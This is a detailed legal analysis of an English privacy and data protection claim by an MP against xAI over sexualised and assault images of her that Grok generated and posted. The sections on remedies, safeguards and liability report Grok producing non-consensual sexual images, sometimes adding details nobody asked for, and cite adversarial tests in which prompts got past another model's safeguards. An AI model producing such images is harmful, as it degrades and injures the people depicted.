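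| Other developers use safeguards that xAI left out | American claims about design | Evidence of what was feasible; not a separate claim |
| The company misled the public about safety | American state consumer law | Very little, because she is not suing over advertising |
| Immunity for content that others provide; free speech limits on legislation | Section 230 and the First Amendment | None |
| Duties of very large platforms; the right to one's portrait | EU Digital Services Act and Dutch copyright law | None |

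The American evidence about safeguards may be more useful to Asato than the American law, because Article 25 of the UK GDPR requires measures that depend partly on the state of the art. If Doe proves that other developers filtered prompts and checked finished images in 2025, Asato could present similar evidence in London. She would need experts to give it, since an English judge will not simply adopt another court's findings of fact.

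The product claims would not transfer to England so easily. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it covers death, injury and some damage to property, not distress on its own. It is also doubtful whether software supplied over the internet counts as a product under the Act.

xAI's case against Harwood has a possible English equivalent. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a defendant who is liable for some damage can ask anyone else liable for the same damage to pay a fair share. If Asato won, xAI could pursue the users who requested the pictures, assuming it could find them and they had any money. The users' guilt would then reduce what xAI finally had to pay, but xAI would still owe Asato the full amount and would bear the risk that a user could not pay his part.

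## What the court could order, and whether Grok could comply

Asato is asking for damages, a declaration, and an order that would require xAI to change how Grok handles requests for pictures of her. Each remedy has its own legal test. If she wins, the damages will probably be small for a company of xAI's size, but complying with the order could cost it far more.

### A declaration

A declaration is a court's formal statement of the legal position between the parties. Asato first has to prove at least one of her two grounds. The judge then has discretion over whether to grant a declaration, and will consider whether it would be fair to both sides and serve a useful purpose. The statement would be the judge's, so xAI would not have to acknowledge anything, although The Next Web described the remedy as a formal acknowledgement that xAI acted unlawfully.

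xAI could object that a reasoned judgment would already contain the same findings. That is a fair point against a declaration that merely calls its conduct unlawful. A more precise one would be worth having, for instance that xAI was the controller when Grok generated the listed pictures. Asato could rely on it if new pictures appeared and the parties disagreed again about who was responsible.

### Damages for misuse of private information

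Asato can recover damages for distress, psychiatric injury or financial loss that the misuse caused. In the phone-hacking litigation against Mirror Group Newspapers, the Court of Appeal accepted in 2015 that a claimant can also recover for losing control of private information, apart from any distress.

The most comparable award for image abuse is the High Court's in *FGX v Gaunt* (2023). Stuart Gaunt secretly filmed his partner naked and asleep, then posted the images on a pornographic website beside a photograph of her face. Mrs Justice Thornton awarded £60,000 in general damages and £37,041.61 for financial losses, including an estimated £21,600 to remove the images from the internet. Lawyers believed it was the first civil case of its type in England and Wales, so the judge based the general damages on cases that were only partly similar.

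| Case | What the defendant did | Award |
|---|---|---|
| *FGX v Gaunt* (2023) | Secretly filmed his partner naked and published the images | £60,000, plus £37,041.61 for financial losses |
| *Reid v Price* (2020) | Showed other people intimate recordings of her former husband | £25,000 |
| *Bull v Desporte* (2019) | Described sex with a former partner in a book; publication limited to 100 copies | £10,000 |
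| *ABC v Willock* (2015) | Sexually abused a pupil of 16 and encouraged her to send indecent images | £25,000 |
| *Mosley v News Group* (2008) | Published secretly filmed footage of a sex party | £60,000 |

The sum in *FGX* was largely compensation for psychiatric injury. The woman had chronic post-traumatic stress disorder and a lasting personality change, and she had moved to a job she could do from home. The judge placed her near the top of a guideline bracket of £23,150 to £59,860 for that disorder. The images were real, and nobody argued about liability because Gaunt never filed a defence.

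*Reid* is a better guide if Asato has no psychiatric diagnosis. Alex Reid had no medical evidence, and the judge compensated him for lost dignity and harm to his self-esteem. The judge thought the case merited at least £25,000, but Reid had limited his claim to that amount because the defendant was bankrupt. On these figures, an award of a few tens of thousands of pounds looks realistic for Asato. Medical evidence could raise it, and a finding that only the video was unlawful could lower it.

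xAI will say that fabricated pictures deserve less than real ones because they told viewers nothing true. Asato can answer that her pictures appeared in public on one of the world's largest social networks, and that the extent of publication is relevant to the amount. xAI would gain little by arguing that a politician should be used to abuse. The judge in *FGX* followed earlier guidance that damages depend on the effect on the particular claimant, so someone with a thin skin may receive more than someone with a thick one.

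The judge in *FGX* included an uplift for aggravated damages in the £60,000 because the defendant, Gaunt, had added the photograph of the woman's face, appeared to have taken payment for the images, and had ignored the proceedings, which deprived her of information about how far the images had spread. The judge kept the uplift modest to avoid compensating the same distress twice.

Only the second feature has a clear parallel here, since Asato can argue that the group earned subscription fees from the abuse. xAI has taken part in the case, and a defendant does not aggravate an injury merely by defending itself. X's refusal to remove the pictures in March would be the most obvious aggravating conduct, but Asato would have to show that xAI was involved.

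### Compensation under Article 82

JURIST lists compensation under Article 82 of the UK GDPR as a separate item in the claim. Asato must prove that xAI infringed the legislation and that she suffered damage as a result, which includes distress under section 168 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that data protection claims do not have to meet a threshold of seriousness, so xAI could not defeat this part of the claim by calling the bikini pictures trivial.

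Damages for loss of control are harder to recover on this ground. The Supreme Court held in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) that loss of control was not damage in itself under the previous Data Protection Act, and xAI would argue that the same is true now.

Article 82 helps Asato answer the argument about users in two ways. First, a controller escapes liability only if it proves that it was not "in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage, which would be hard to prove for the company whose system made the picture. Second, where several controllers took part in the same processing, each owes the claimant the full amount, so if the judge found that xAI and a user were joint controllers, Asato could recover everything from xAI.

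Asato would not receive two full sums for the same distress. In *FGX*, Mrs Justice Thornton assessed two separate wrongs with overlapping facts and made one award.

### The test for a compliance order

Section 167 allows the court to make the order Asato wants. If a judge finds that her data protection rights were infringed, the judge may order a controller, or a processor acting for it, to take or refrain from specified steps, and may set a deadline for each. The order must aim to secure compliance with data protection law.

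Asato therefore needs to win on data protection to get this order. If she won only on privacy, she would have to ask for an injunction under the court's general powers. She does not have to wait for the Information Commissioner, because Article 79, which Eduverse's *Enforcement, remedies and penalties* reproduces, gives her a right to a judicial remedy alongside any complaint to the Commissioner.

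The judge can refuse the order even after finding infringement. According to Claims Journal, xAI says that Asato is not entitled to it, but the report does not give the company's reasons. xAI could argue that an order would serve no purpose because it has removed the worst images and changed Grok since January. The latest reported finding of new sexualised pictures is from April, so Asato will need fresh evidence at a trial that the risk remains.

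The closest English precedent is *Mosley v Google* (2015). Max Mosley sought an order under the old Data Protection Act to stop Google from showing intimate images of him in its search results. The High Court refused Google's request to throw out the claim. The two sides agreed that Google could block individual images without disproportionate effort, as it already did with child abuse material. They settled before trial, so no judge decided whether Mosley should have his order. He was asking Google to recognise pictures that already existed, which is much easier than preventing new ones.

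### What the order would cover

Asato's three requests are each less precise than they sound. She wants xAI to delete every copy of the images, take "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok cannot make manipulated images of her, and stop training on her data.

Reports describe the ban on new images in at least three ways. JURIST refers to "images of her", which would include an ordinary portrait. GDN Online, carrying a Reuters report, refers in one place to "manipulated images" and in another to non-consensual sexualised ones. A ban on manipulated images would stop a cartoonist from asking Grok for a caricature of Asato, and might stop her own staff from brightening a campaign photograph. The judge would have to consider freedom of expression before ordering a ban that broad. A ban on sexualised images fits the wrong she complains of and is much easier to justify.

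The Next Web called the proposed order "narrower and more concrete than a policy". A judge would still have to define "effective" and "permanent", because a company that can be punished for disobeying must be able to tell what the order requires.

Deletion is the simplest order to comply with, although removing a post from public view does not erase the file. xAI may still have the picture in its logs, backups or training data. It should not erase everything before trial, because the pictures are evidence and parties have to preserve documents. It also cannot delete copies that strangers have saved.

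A ban on training with "her data" could be very wide. Asato is an MP, and her name appears in news reports, parliamentary records and voting lists. If xAI removed all of that from the training data, Grok would have less information about a public representative and might still produce the pictures. A ban on training the image model on photographs and videos of her would relate more closely to the harm.

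### Refusing edits and recognising Asato

The most reliable measure would be for xAI to make Grok refuse to edit any photograph that appears to show a real person, which would not require Grok to recognise Asato. OpenAI did something similar when it launched the video generator Sora 2 in September 2025. It blocked uploads of images showing photorealistic people, and let users put a real person's likeness in a video only if that person had recorded themselves and given permission. Refusing all such edits would also stop users from changing the background in holiday photographs of themselves.

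Refusing only sexual edits of real people restricts users much less than a broader ban, and xAI would struggle to argue that this is unworkable after X's January rule on revealing clothing. However, the system has to classify edits as sexual or not, and it will sometimes block non-sexual edits and allow sexual ones.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports how often Sora 2's safeguards failed in the company's own tests. With prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, about 2% of attempts at sexual content using a person's likeness produced something unsafe. The safeguards also wrongly refused about 2% of acceptable requests in that category. These figures show what was achievable in 2025, but they don't measure how Grok performs.

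Even a 2% miss rate would let many pictures through on a large service. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a user would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one picture in 50 attempts. Attempts are not really independent, and a company can suspend an account after repeated refusals, which may help as much as a better filter.

A filter that blocks names, like the one described in *Getty*, is cheap and needs no biometric data. But it cannot recognise a person in a photograph when the request does not name her, and the edits on X usually started from a photograph. The filter could also refuse harmless requests about Asato unless xAI combined it with a check for sexual content.

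Face recognition would close much of that gap. xAI would turn photographs of Asato into a template, a set of numbers describing her face, and compare each uploaded or generated face with it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face recognition software, has found that the best algorithms miss fewer than 1% of true matches between good photographs, even when set to allow only about one false match per million comparisons. Accuracy falls with poor photographs. In 2019, the institute found that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some demographic groups than for others.

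False matches would hardly matter if xAI had to check images against Asato's face alone. Grok was posting roughly 420,000 images a day around the new year. Assuming one face per image and one false match per million comparisons, the check would wrongly flag an image about once every two or three days. If 100,000 people had the same protection, it would wrongly flag about 42,000 images a day, a tenth of the total. xAI could reduce wrong refusals by blocking only images that both match a protected face and look sexual.

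The privacy problem is larger. Asato can consent to xAI holding a template of her face, although she may not want to give one to the company she is suing. But the system would also scan the faces of other people, who have not consented. In the *Bridges* litigation over police facial recognition in South Wales, the High Court held in 2019 that the cameras processed the biometric data of everyone they scanned, including people whose data the police deleted almost immediately. xAI would need a lawful justification for scanning strangers' faces to protect Asato's. A general refusal to make sexual edits avoids this problem, so it is the better starting point even in a case about one woman.

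### Checking the picture and changing the model

xAI can also screen the finished picture before Grok posts it. This matters particularly on Asato's account of the assault video, because a check on the user's words would not catch details that Grok added later. Screening every picture takes computing power and slows the reply slightly. For the pictures already in the case, xAI could keep a digital fingerprint, known as a hash, and block copies without keeping the pictures themselves. A hash does nothing against a new picture.

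Removing Asato from the trained model is the least dependable measure. An engineer cannot simply delete her photographs from the model, because it does not store them as files. xAI could retrain the model without her photographs, which is expensive, or use "unlearning" methods that adjust an existing model to suppress a person or subject. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between methods that steer an image model away from a subject and methods that make it unlikely to produce the subject at all. Lu and colleagues developed several tests to tell the two apart, because a model can pass a simple test and still be able to produce what its developer tried to erase.

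*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2024) raises a more basic problem, which is that removing information from a model does not guarantee that the model will stop producing an unwanted output. Grok users, for example, can supply a photograph that was never in the training data. Unlearning might make it harder for Grok to produce Asato's likeness from her name alone, but it would do little to stop Grok from editing a photograph of her that a user supplies.

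### Every image, or reasonable steps?

If the order required xAI to prevent every sexual image of Asato made without her consent, a single new one would be a breach, and she would not have to argue about the quality of a filter. A respectable legal argument supports such an order. If making one of these images is unlawful processing, data protection law does not allow xAI to make even a small number of them.

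No known filter is perfect, so xAI could be in contempt of court because one determined user got past good safeguards. The only certain way to comply might be to switch off image generation, which would affect millions of people with no connection to the case. Article 25 requires "appropriate" measures, and an order to secure compliance should not require much more than the law does.

If the court ordered xAI to take reasonable steps, xAI could do very little and call it reasonable, and Asato knows too little about Grok to show otherwise. The judge would need some way to measure xAI's compliance.

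The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem in *UPC Telekabel* (2014), where an internet provider was ordered to block a pirate film site. It allowed a court to order the result without choosing the method, provided the company could avoid a penalty by showing that it had taken all reasonable measures. Those measures had to make access at least difficult, without needlessly blocking lawful material. A judge could fairly expect more from xAI, whose own system generates the images, than from a provider that had not made the films.

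English judges also dislike orders that would bring the parties back to court repeatedly. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket stay open, and contrasted orders to carry on an activity with orders to achieve a result, which a court can check more easily. An injunction against a person holding known photographs is easy to supervise. Ashby, in *Protecting Privacy In The Age Of Revenge Porn*, describes one from March 2025, which stopped a woman from disclosing naked photographs of a man after she had demanded money. An order about Grok's future output needs more detail. One that a judge could supervise might read:

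1. Within 28 days, xAI must delete the pictures listed in the schedule from every system it controls. Its solicitors may keep one sealed copy as evidence, and xAI may keep hashes to block further copies.
2. xAI must not use those pictures to train any model. It must take reasonable steps to exclude photographs and videos of Ms Asato from the future training of its image and video models.
3. xAI must take all reasonable steps to stop Grok from making a nude, sexual or sexually violent picture that a viewer would recognise as Ms Asato, unless she has agreed in writing.
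4. If she reports such a picture, xAI must remove it from the systems it controls within 24 hours. Within 14 days, it must explain in writing how Grok made the picture and what it has changed.
5. Every three months for two years, an independent expert must test Grok and report to both sides. The expert must count harmful pictures that Grok makes and harmless requests that it refuses.
6. xAI may use a template of Ms Asato's face only with her written consent, and must delete it if she withdraws that consent.
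7. Either side may ask the court to change this order if the technology or the risk changes.

The expert could test Grok on consenting volunteers, as Offlimits did in the Dutch case, so that nobody has to generate more pictures of Asato. The volunteers would need the same protection as Asato. If Grok refused all 300 requests in a representative sample, the expert could be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such requests.

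This draft is weaker than what Asato wants, because it would not make every new picture a breach and its testing would end after two years. xAI could also avoid a contested order by giving the court a formal promise in similar terms, called an undertaking. Breaking an undertaking can be contempt of court, unlike breaking a promise made in a post on X.

### Serving the claim and the question of jurisdiction

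The defendant, X.AI LLC, is American. Ex Populus, which sued it in California in 2025, described it as a Nevada limited liability company. An English claimant usually needs the court's permission to serve a claim on a defendant in the United States. She has to show that there is a serious issue to be tried, that she has a good arguable case that her claim fits one of the categories listed in the court rules, and that England is the proper place for the trial.

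Asato would have had a good case for permission to serve xAI outside England. One of the categories covers misuse of private information where the claimant suffered detriment in England. In *Vidal-Hall v Google* (2015), the Court of Appeal allowed three British users to serve privacy and data protection claims on Google in California. Press reports do not describe how Asato's lawyers served xAI. As an example of how such service can work, Offlimits asked in its summons for someone competent in Texas to serve X Corp. as Texas law prescribes.

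xAI does not appear to have disputed the High Court's jurisdiction. A defendant who wants to do so must apply soon after acknowledging the claim, or the court treats it as having accepted jurisdiction, and Claims Journal's account of the defence mentions no challenge. The terms of service that xAI invoked against Ashley St. Clair in Texas would be a weak basis for moving Asato's case, because her claim does not arise from her own use of Grok.

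### Enforcing a judgment against xAI

If xAI refused to pay damages, Asato could pursue any property xAI has in England, including money that British businesses owe the company. She could not simply seize the assets of X's British company, which is a separate legal person.

Otherwise, she would have to go to an American court. Nevada and Texas both have laws for recognising foreign money judgments, and because xAI chose to defend the case in London, it would find it harder to argue in those states that the High Court had no power over it. The Hague Judgments Convention, in force in Britain since July 2025, would not help, because it excludes privacy claims.

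The SPEECH Act, a federal statute from 2010, could be a serious obstacle to enforcing an English judgment in the United States. Congress passed it to protect Americans from foreign libel judgments, but its definition of defamation also covers similar claims that speech caused emotional distress or put someone in a false light. Asato could argue that her claim falls outside that definition because it concerns consent and the use of her data, not false statements. If it falls within the definition, she would have to show that English law protected speech as well as the First Amendment does, or that an American court would also have held xAI liable. xAI might also rely on section 230, because the SPEECH Act requires foreign judgments against online services to be consistent with it.

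The compliance order would be harder still to enforce abroad, since the Nevada and Texas legislation covers only sums of money. The High Court can punish contempt by fining a company, seizing its assets in England or, in serious cases, imprisoning a responsible director, though it has little practical power over a director who stays in America. Dutch courts can attach an automatic daily penalty to an order, but an English judge would not normally do so. Asato would have to return to court and prove a breach beyond reasonable doubt. Her best evidence would be the expert's test reports and xAI's written explanations.

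## What each possible ruling would mean for other AI developers

A judgment against xAI would matter to other developers even if Asato could never enforce it in America, because English judges would have to consider its reasoning in later cases over AI-generated images. Its effect would depend on which court ruled and which point decided the case.

### What a ruling binds

In *Willers v Joyce*, the Supreme Court summarised the rules of precedent (Neuberger, 2016). A High Court decision on a point of law binds circuit judges, who rank below the High Court. It does not strictly bind other High Court judges, but they should generally follow it unless they have a powerful reason not to. If two High Court judges have already disagreed, a third should normally follow the later decision.

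Later courts have to follow only the legal reasoning that led to the result. If the judge found that xAI ran the Grok account, that would be a fact about xAI, so somebody suing another developer would have to prove the equivalent about that developer. A judge's remarks on points that did not affect the result may persuade later courts but do not bind them. For example, if Asato lost because the pictures were neither private nor her data, anything the judge added about whether xAI or its users made them would not be binding.

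A ruling on appeal would carry more force. A Court of Appeal decision binds every High Court judge and, with limited exceptions, the Court of Appeal itself, while a Supreme Court decision binds both. Appeal judges rarely overturn findings of fact, so an appeal would probably focus on the legal questions that matter to other developers. Neuberger noted that, on the traditional view, even the highest court's judgments in English appeals are at most highly persuasive in Scotland. But the UK GDPR applies across the UK, so a Scottish judge would have good reason to follow the data protection part of a ruling.

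A settlement would leave the law unsettled for other developers, as it did when Max Mosley settled with Google. xAI could pay Asato and promise to change Grok without admitting that it was a controller or that a fake picture can be private. In privacy cases the parties can arrange for a statement in open court, which might give Asato some public vindication but would not set a precedent. A company that expects more claims has a reason to settle the first one. Asato has a reason to refuse, because she says she is suing to hold xAI accountable for its design choices, but a claimant who turns down an offer and then wins less can face heavy legal costs.

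### Where a developer's control weakens

How much control developers keep over an image model depends on how they offer it to the public. Some release the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computer.

| What the developer does | Control over instructions and filters | Control over who sees the picture | What it can do after a complaint |
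|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a chatbot and publishes its images | Full | Full, if it runs the account | Delete the post, block similar requests, suspend the user |
| Returns images privately to the user | Full | None once the user has the picture | Block similar requests and suspend the user, but not recall the picture |
| Supplies a model to other companies | Shared with the deployer | None; the deployer and its users decide | Change the model or cut off the deployer |
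| Releases downloadable weights | Only before release, and users may remove the safeguards | None | Improve the next version; existing copies keep working |

A company can appear in more than one row. xAI's Grok posts pictures publicly on X and also makes them privately in its app, and Stability AI ran its own image service while letting people download its model. A ruling could therefore make a developer liable for one product but not another.

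The next table gives a developer's estimated exposure under each ruling, assuming that a user asked for a sexual picture of a real woman without her consent and that the developer's safeguards were weak.

| Ruling | Publishes its images | Returns them privately | Supplies other companies | Releases weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asato wins on both grounds | High | High on data protection, uncertain on privacy | Moderate, probably shared with the deployer | Low, mainly for training |
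| She wins on data protection only | High | High | Moderate | Low, mainly for training |
| She wins on privacy only | High | Uncertain | Low | Very low |
| She loses because the fakes are neither private nor her data | Low for obvious fakes | Low for obvious fakes | Low for obvious fakes | Very low |
| She loses because the user is responsible | Low, except for details nobody requested | Low, with the same exception | Very low | Very low |

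### If Asato wins

If Asato won on both grounds, other courts could take two rules from the judgment. The first is that a company running an image generator is a controller of the personal data its system uses to make a picture, even though the user chose the subject. The second is that a sexual fake of a real person can be private information even if nobody believes it is real, and that a company misuses that information if its system makes and posts the picture.

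The data protection rule would apply almost unchanged to a service that returns pictures privately, because the system processes the photograph before anyone publishes anything. The privacy rule fits less well, because the company has shown the picture only to the user who asked for it, and he knows it is invented. A judge could still hold that making the picture was a "use" of private information, but the damages would probably be small unless the user shared it, and the user would then be the publisher.

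A developer that supplies other companies could argue that the deployer chose the service's purpose. For example, a clothes shop might build a virtual fitting room on another company's model, and a customer might use it to make an image of a colleague undressed. The ICO already thinks such a developer and deployer are more likely to be joint controllers, and a ruling for Asato would support that view. The ruling would not settle the question, because xAI trained the model, instructed it and ran the service itself.

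When somebody downloads a model's weights and edits a photograph on his own computer, the developer never receives or processes the photograph. The developer would be responsible for its own training, and perhaps for personal data that remained in the weights, but not for the edit. The duty to build in data protection binds only controllers, so it would not help the woman in the picture either.

Asato could win on data protection alone if the judge accepted xAI's argument that nobody can expect privacy in an implausible picture. For companies that run their own systems, that outcome would be nearly as serious as losing on both grounds, because the compliance order depends on the data protection ground. The rule would also extend beyond sexual images, because a chatbot's written answer about a living person is personal data too. A man whom a chatbot falsely called a fraudster could argue that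 its developer was the controller of that sentence. Because a controller must be able to show that it complied, developers would want to keep records of what they tested before launch and why they chose their filters.

The judge might instead hold that xAI became a controller because Grok rewrote the users' requests. That would be a much smaller defeat for the industry, because developers could switch off prompt rewriting for pictures of real people or check that it never added sexual details.

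A win on privacy alone is probably the least likely of the five results, because a judge who found that xAI itself had used Asato's information would struggle to deny that xAI decided how its system processed it. Asato could still win on privacy alone if the UK GDPR did not cover what xAI did in America. The ruling would mainly affect companies that publish their chatbots' pictures. It might help victims more in claims against users than in claims against developers, because a woman could sue the man who made and posted a fake of her without proving that it had fooled anyone.

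### If she loses

If Asato lost because fake pictures carry no expectation of privacy and are not her data, everyone involved in making or storing such pictures would benefit, including AI developers, users and the sites that host them. An obviously fictional picture of a real person would fall outside both privacy and data protection law. But Asato's lawyers would have good grounds for seeking permission to appeal, because the High Court would have to explain why a degrading picture of her was not information relating to her under *Nowak*, the ruling on exam scripts, and why editing a genuine photograph of her did not count as processing her data.

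This defence would also become less useful as image models improved, because it depends on viewers recognising the picture as fake, and developers compete to make their pictures look real. A visible label might help developers. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that EU law already requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format. However, a person looking at the picture may not see that mark.

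The judge could also rule against Asato by holding the user responsible, which would mean that a developer is not liable for a picture its general-purpose system makes at a user's request. Grok made the pictures and its account posted them. If xAI is not liable on those facts, a company that only supplied a model or released its weights almost certainly isn't either. But if xAI loses, a later court could easily limit that ruling to developers that publish the pictures. Other developers therefore have more to gain from this result than to lose from a win for Asato.

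The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel that published a statement on AI liability in July, gives some support to the view that the user is responsible. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the panel thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. English judges have adopted the panel's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes. However, this passage concerns harm that is not deliberate, so it does not fit Asato's claim exactly, and its exceptions fit Grok as it was in early January fairly well.

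The judge might excuse xAI for what users requested but still hold it liable for details that Grok added, or for pictures made after a clear complaint. A ruling that excused xAI only for plain bikini requests would protect other developers less than they might expect from the headlines.

### Facts that could confine the ruling to Grok

Judges usually decide no more than they need to, and Grok had several features that would let a judge rule narrowly. Many developers collect pictures from the internet and rewrite prompts, but few publish the images their users request, so public posting is probably the easiest way to distinguish Grok from an ordinary image generator.

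A ruling could also be limited to developers that gave their models instructions like xAI's. Besides the lines about good intent and adult content, Asato's lawyers cite one that reads, according to GDN Online, "There are no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes." The word "fictional" helps xAI a little. A developer that had told its model to refuse sexual pictures of real people could argue that a ruling based on such instructions did not apply to its product.

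The ruling would be narrowest if the judge held xAI liable only for content that no user had requested. Under that ruling, a developer would not be liable if its system produced only what users requested, however degrading the request.

According to Computer Weekly, Asato's solicitor, Ravi Naik, sees the case as a test of the general principle that companies that develop AI are answerable for its design. But the facts most likely to win her case don't apply to other developers, and a judgment that relied on them would establish much less than that principle.

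### How other developers treat pictures of real people

Developers have published different rules on editing images of real people. OpenAI's launch rules for Sora 2 depended on consent and blocked uploads of photorealistic people. Stability AI's filter checked for celebrities' names, so it might not protect people who aren't famous.

xAI's rules depend on what the picture shows. In January it announced "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content, as Computer Weekly reports. But its block on generating images of people in revealing clothing applied only "where it's illegal", in the words Claims Journal quotes, and a bikini edit may be lawful in many places. Under OpenAI's launch rule, a user who tried to start from a news photograph of Asato would have failed at the upload, whatever he planned to do with it.

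However, a published rule does not guarantee how a system will behave, and NBC's findings about Grok came three months after the "zero tolerance" announcement.

The duty to design for data protection depends partly on the state of the art, so each large developer that adopts a strict rule makes it harder for the others to argue that such a rule is impractical. A court that found xAI in breach would still not be ordering every developer to copy OpenAI.

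### Would liability spread to other wrongs?

Slaughter and May said in June that if the courts accepted developer liability for misuse of private information, they might later extend it to other civil wrongs. As examples, the firm cited American claims against Google for defamatory statements in its AI-written search summaries and against OpenAI over a mass shooting suspect's alleged use of ChatGPT.

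Defamation is the more plausible of the two, because a false statement can do harm as soon as other people read it, much as a picture of Asato did when Grok posted it. But defamation law is already developing without her case. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports the Taskforce's suggestion that a developer which only licensed its model could count as the publisher of a defamatory statement, if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. A company that supplies its model over the internet and can filter the answers might have that ability, but one that released the weights a year ago does not.

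They also describe a gap in a statutory defence for website operators. The defence assumes that somebody "posted" the statement, but it is unclear who, if anyone, posts a sentence that an AI system wrote. A finding in Asato's case about who published Grok's replies might help fill that gap, even though it would come from a different area of law.

The shooting is a much weaker comparison. Grok made the picture that Asato complains of, whereas a man who shoots people after a chatbot gives him advice commits the violence himself, and a court would have to decide whether the advice contributed to it. A ruling for Asato would have little bearing on developers whose systems give information that someone later uses to hurt others.

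A narrow ruling looks more likely than a general one. The privacy tort protects only private information, and English judges tend to extend the law one case at a time. The prediction is more convincing for data protection law, which already covers written answers as well as pictures. A claimant there would only need to show that the developer was the controller, without asking the court to recognise a new wrong.

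### Further claimants

When Asato filed her claim, she called on anyone in the UK whose image or video had been misused with Grok to come forward and support it, according to Computer Weekly. Her solicitors, AWO, set up a service in June to help people get manipulated pictures of themselves taken down. Lucie Audibert told Computer Weekly in July that the service had received a "substantial number" of inquiries. Those inquiries may not lead to lawsuits, and AWO has given no figure in press reports for how many of these people it represents or how many intend to sue. Slaughter and May saw indications in June that similar claims were waiting.

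Some of those claims might be easier than Asato's. xAI could not rely on a political debate if the claimant were a nurse or a student who had never spoken about Grok in public, and a court would protect a child more strongly still. But each claimant would have to prove her own facts, because findings in Asato's case would not normally bind xAI in a claim by somebody else. One person would also find it hard to sue for damages on behalf of everyone, because the Supreme Court held in *Lloyd v Google* that such claims needed proof of each person's damage.

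A win for Asato would give other victims and their lawyers more reason to sue developers, because they could expect lower courts to follow the ruling. If 1,000 claimants each won £20,000, for example, it would cost a developer £20 million before legal fees. That might persuade a company to pay for better safeguards when a single £20,000 award would not.

### What victims gain and what other users lose

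As of July, no victim of Grok's deepfakes had received redress, according to Computer Weekly. A ruling against xAI would give victims an identifiable defendant with money, unlike most anonymous users. It could also prevent some images from being made. Slaughter and May thought the case could push developers to add safeguards before they release a model.

Liability could lead developers to block too much. A developer may have to pay damages for allowing one unlawful picture, but would lose at most some customers by refusing a hundred lawful edits. A cautious company would therefore have a reason to refuse any edit of a real person, including a cartoonist's caricature of a minister or a shop's picture of a model who agreed to advertise its swimwear.

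This objection is strong against a rule covering every manipulated picture, but much weaker against a rule about sexual pictures made without consent, because few lawful uses resemble those. A judge could limit the harm by holding that reasonable safeguards are enough, so that one failure does not automatically make a developer liable.

Strict rules for well-known services may also send some users elsewhere. In a three-month investigation described by Deepfake Watch, an Indian publication, the journalist Adrija Bose and the civic technology group Tattle traced the supply chain behind "nudify" tools. It includes open-weight models, Chinese software, European servers and local payment agents, and people copy the software after a takedown. No ruling against xAI would reach most of that trade. But those tools take some effort to find, whereas on X a man could request an image by typing a sentence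 under a woman's own post, so making that harder would still protect many people.

### The EU ban that already applies

Developers that sell in the EU face a ban on nudification apps whatever the High Court decides. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December. EU lawmakers agreed in March to add it to the AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, and The Next Web reported that the scandal over Grok was part of the reason.

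The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) includes rules on realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A provider, usually the developer, may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to make such material. A general-purpose system is also banned if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct reported misuse.

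That second part addresses the argument about users more directly than any English statute does. A provider must plan for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round its safeguards, so it cannot defend a system with no safeguards by blaming the user who made the request. The measures suggested in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. An English judge could treat this list as evidence of what developers can reasonably do.

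Much of xAI's argument about implausibility would also fail under the ban, because under the recitals the body must be depicted realistically but the scene need not be. For example, the ban would cover a photorealistic nude picture of an MP on the moon.

Yet the ban probably would not cover many of the pictures in Asato's case. The recitals exclude partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so the ban would not cover an ordinary bikini edit. It may not cover the assault video either, because the video shows no nudity and, according to news reports, depicts the preparation for an attack. Her English claim is broader, because it depends on private information and the use of her data, not on how much of her body a picture shows.

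Under any of the five rulings, English law would hardly affect companies that release weights, but the EU ban applies to them when they put a system on the market. The recitals take account of how a provider distributes its system, including open-source releases, when they describe what it must do about misuse discovered later. Much will depend on whether removing a model's safeguards counts as a "significant technical modification". If it doesn't, a developer may have to build safeguards that are hard to remove.

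Breaking the ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although Jarovsky notes that small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two. The European Commission would probably handle a case about Grok on X, because it supervises AI systems built into very large platforms. The fines would not compensate the people pictured, but the regulation expressly preserves national remedies for privacy, dignity and image rights, so people in the EU can still bring claims like Asato's in their own courts.

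EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, criticises lawmakers in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) for rushing the prohibitions and adding them through the wrong process, when the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day into the ban, that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. It is too soon to judge the ban, but a large company with European customers and assets will be much easier to fine than the people who run those sites.
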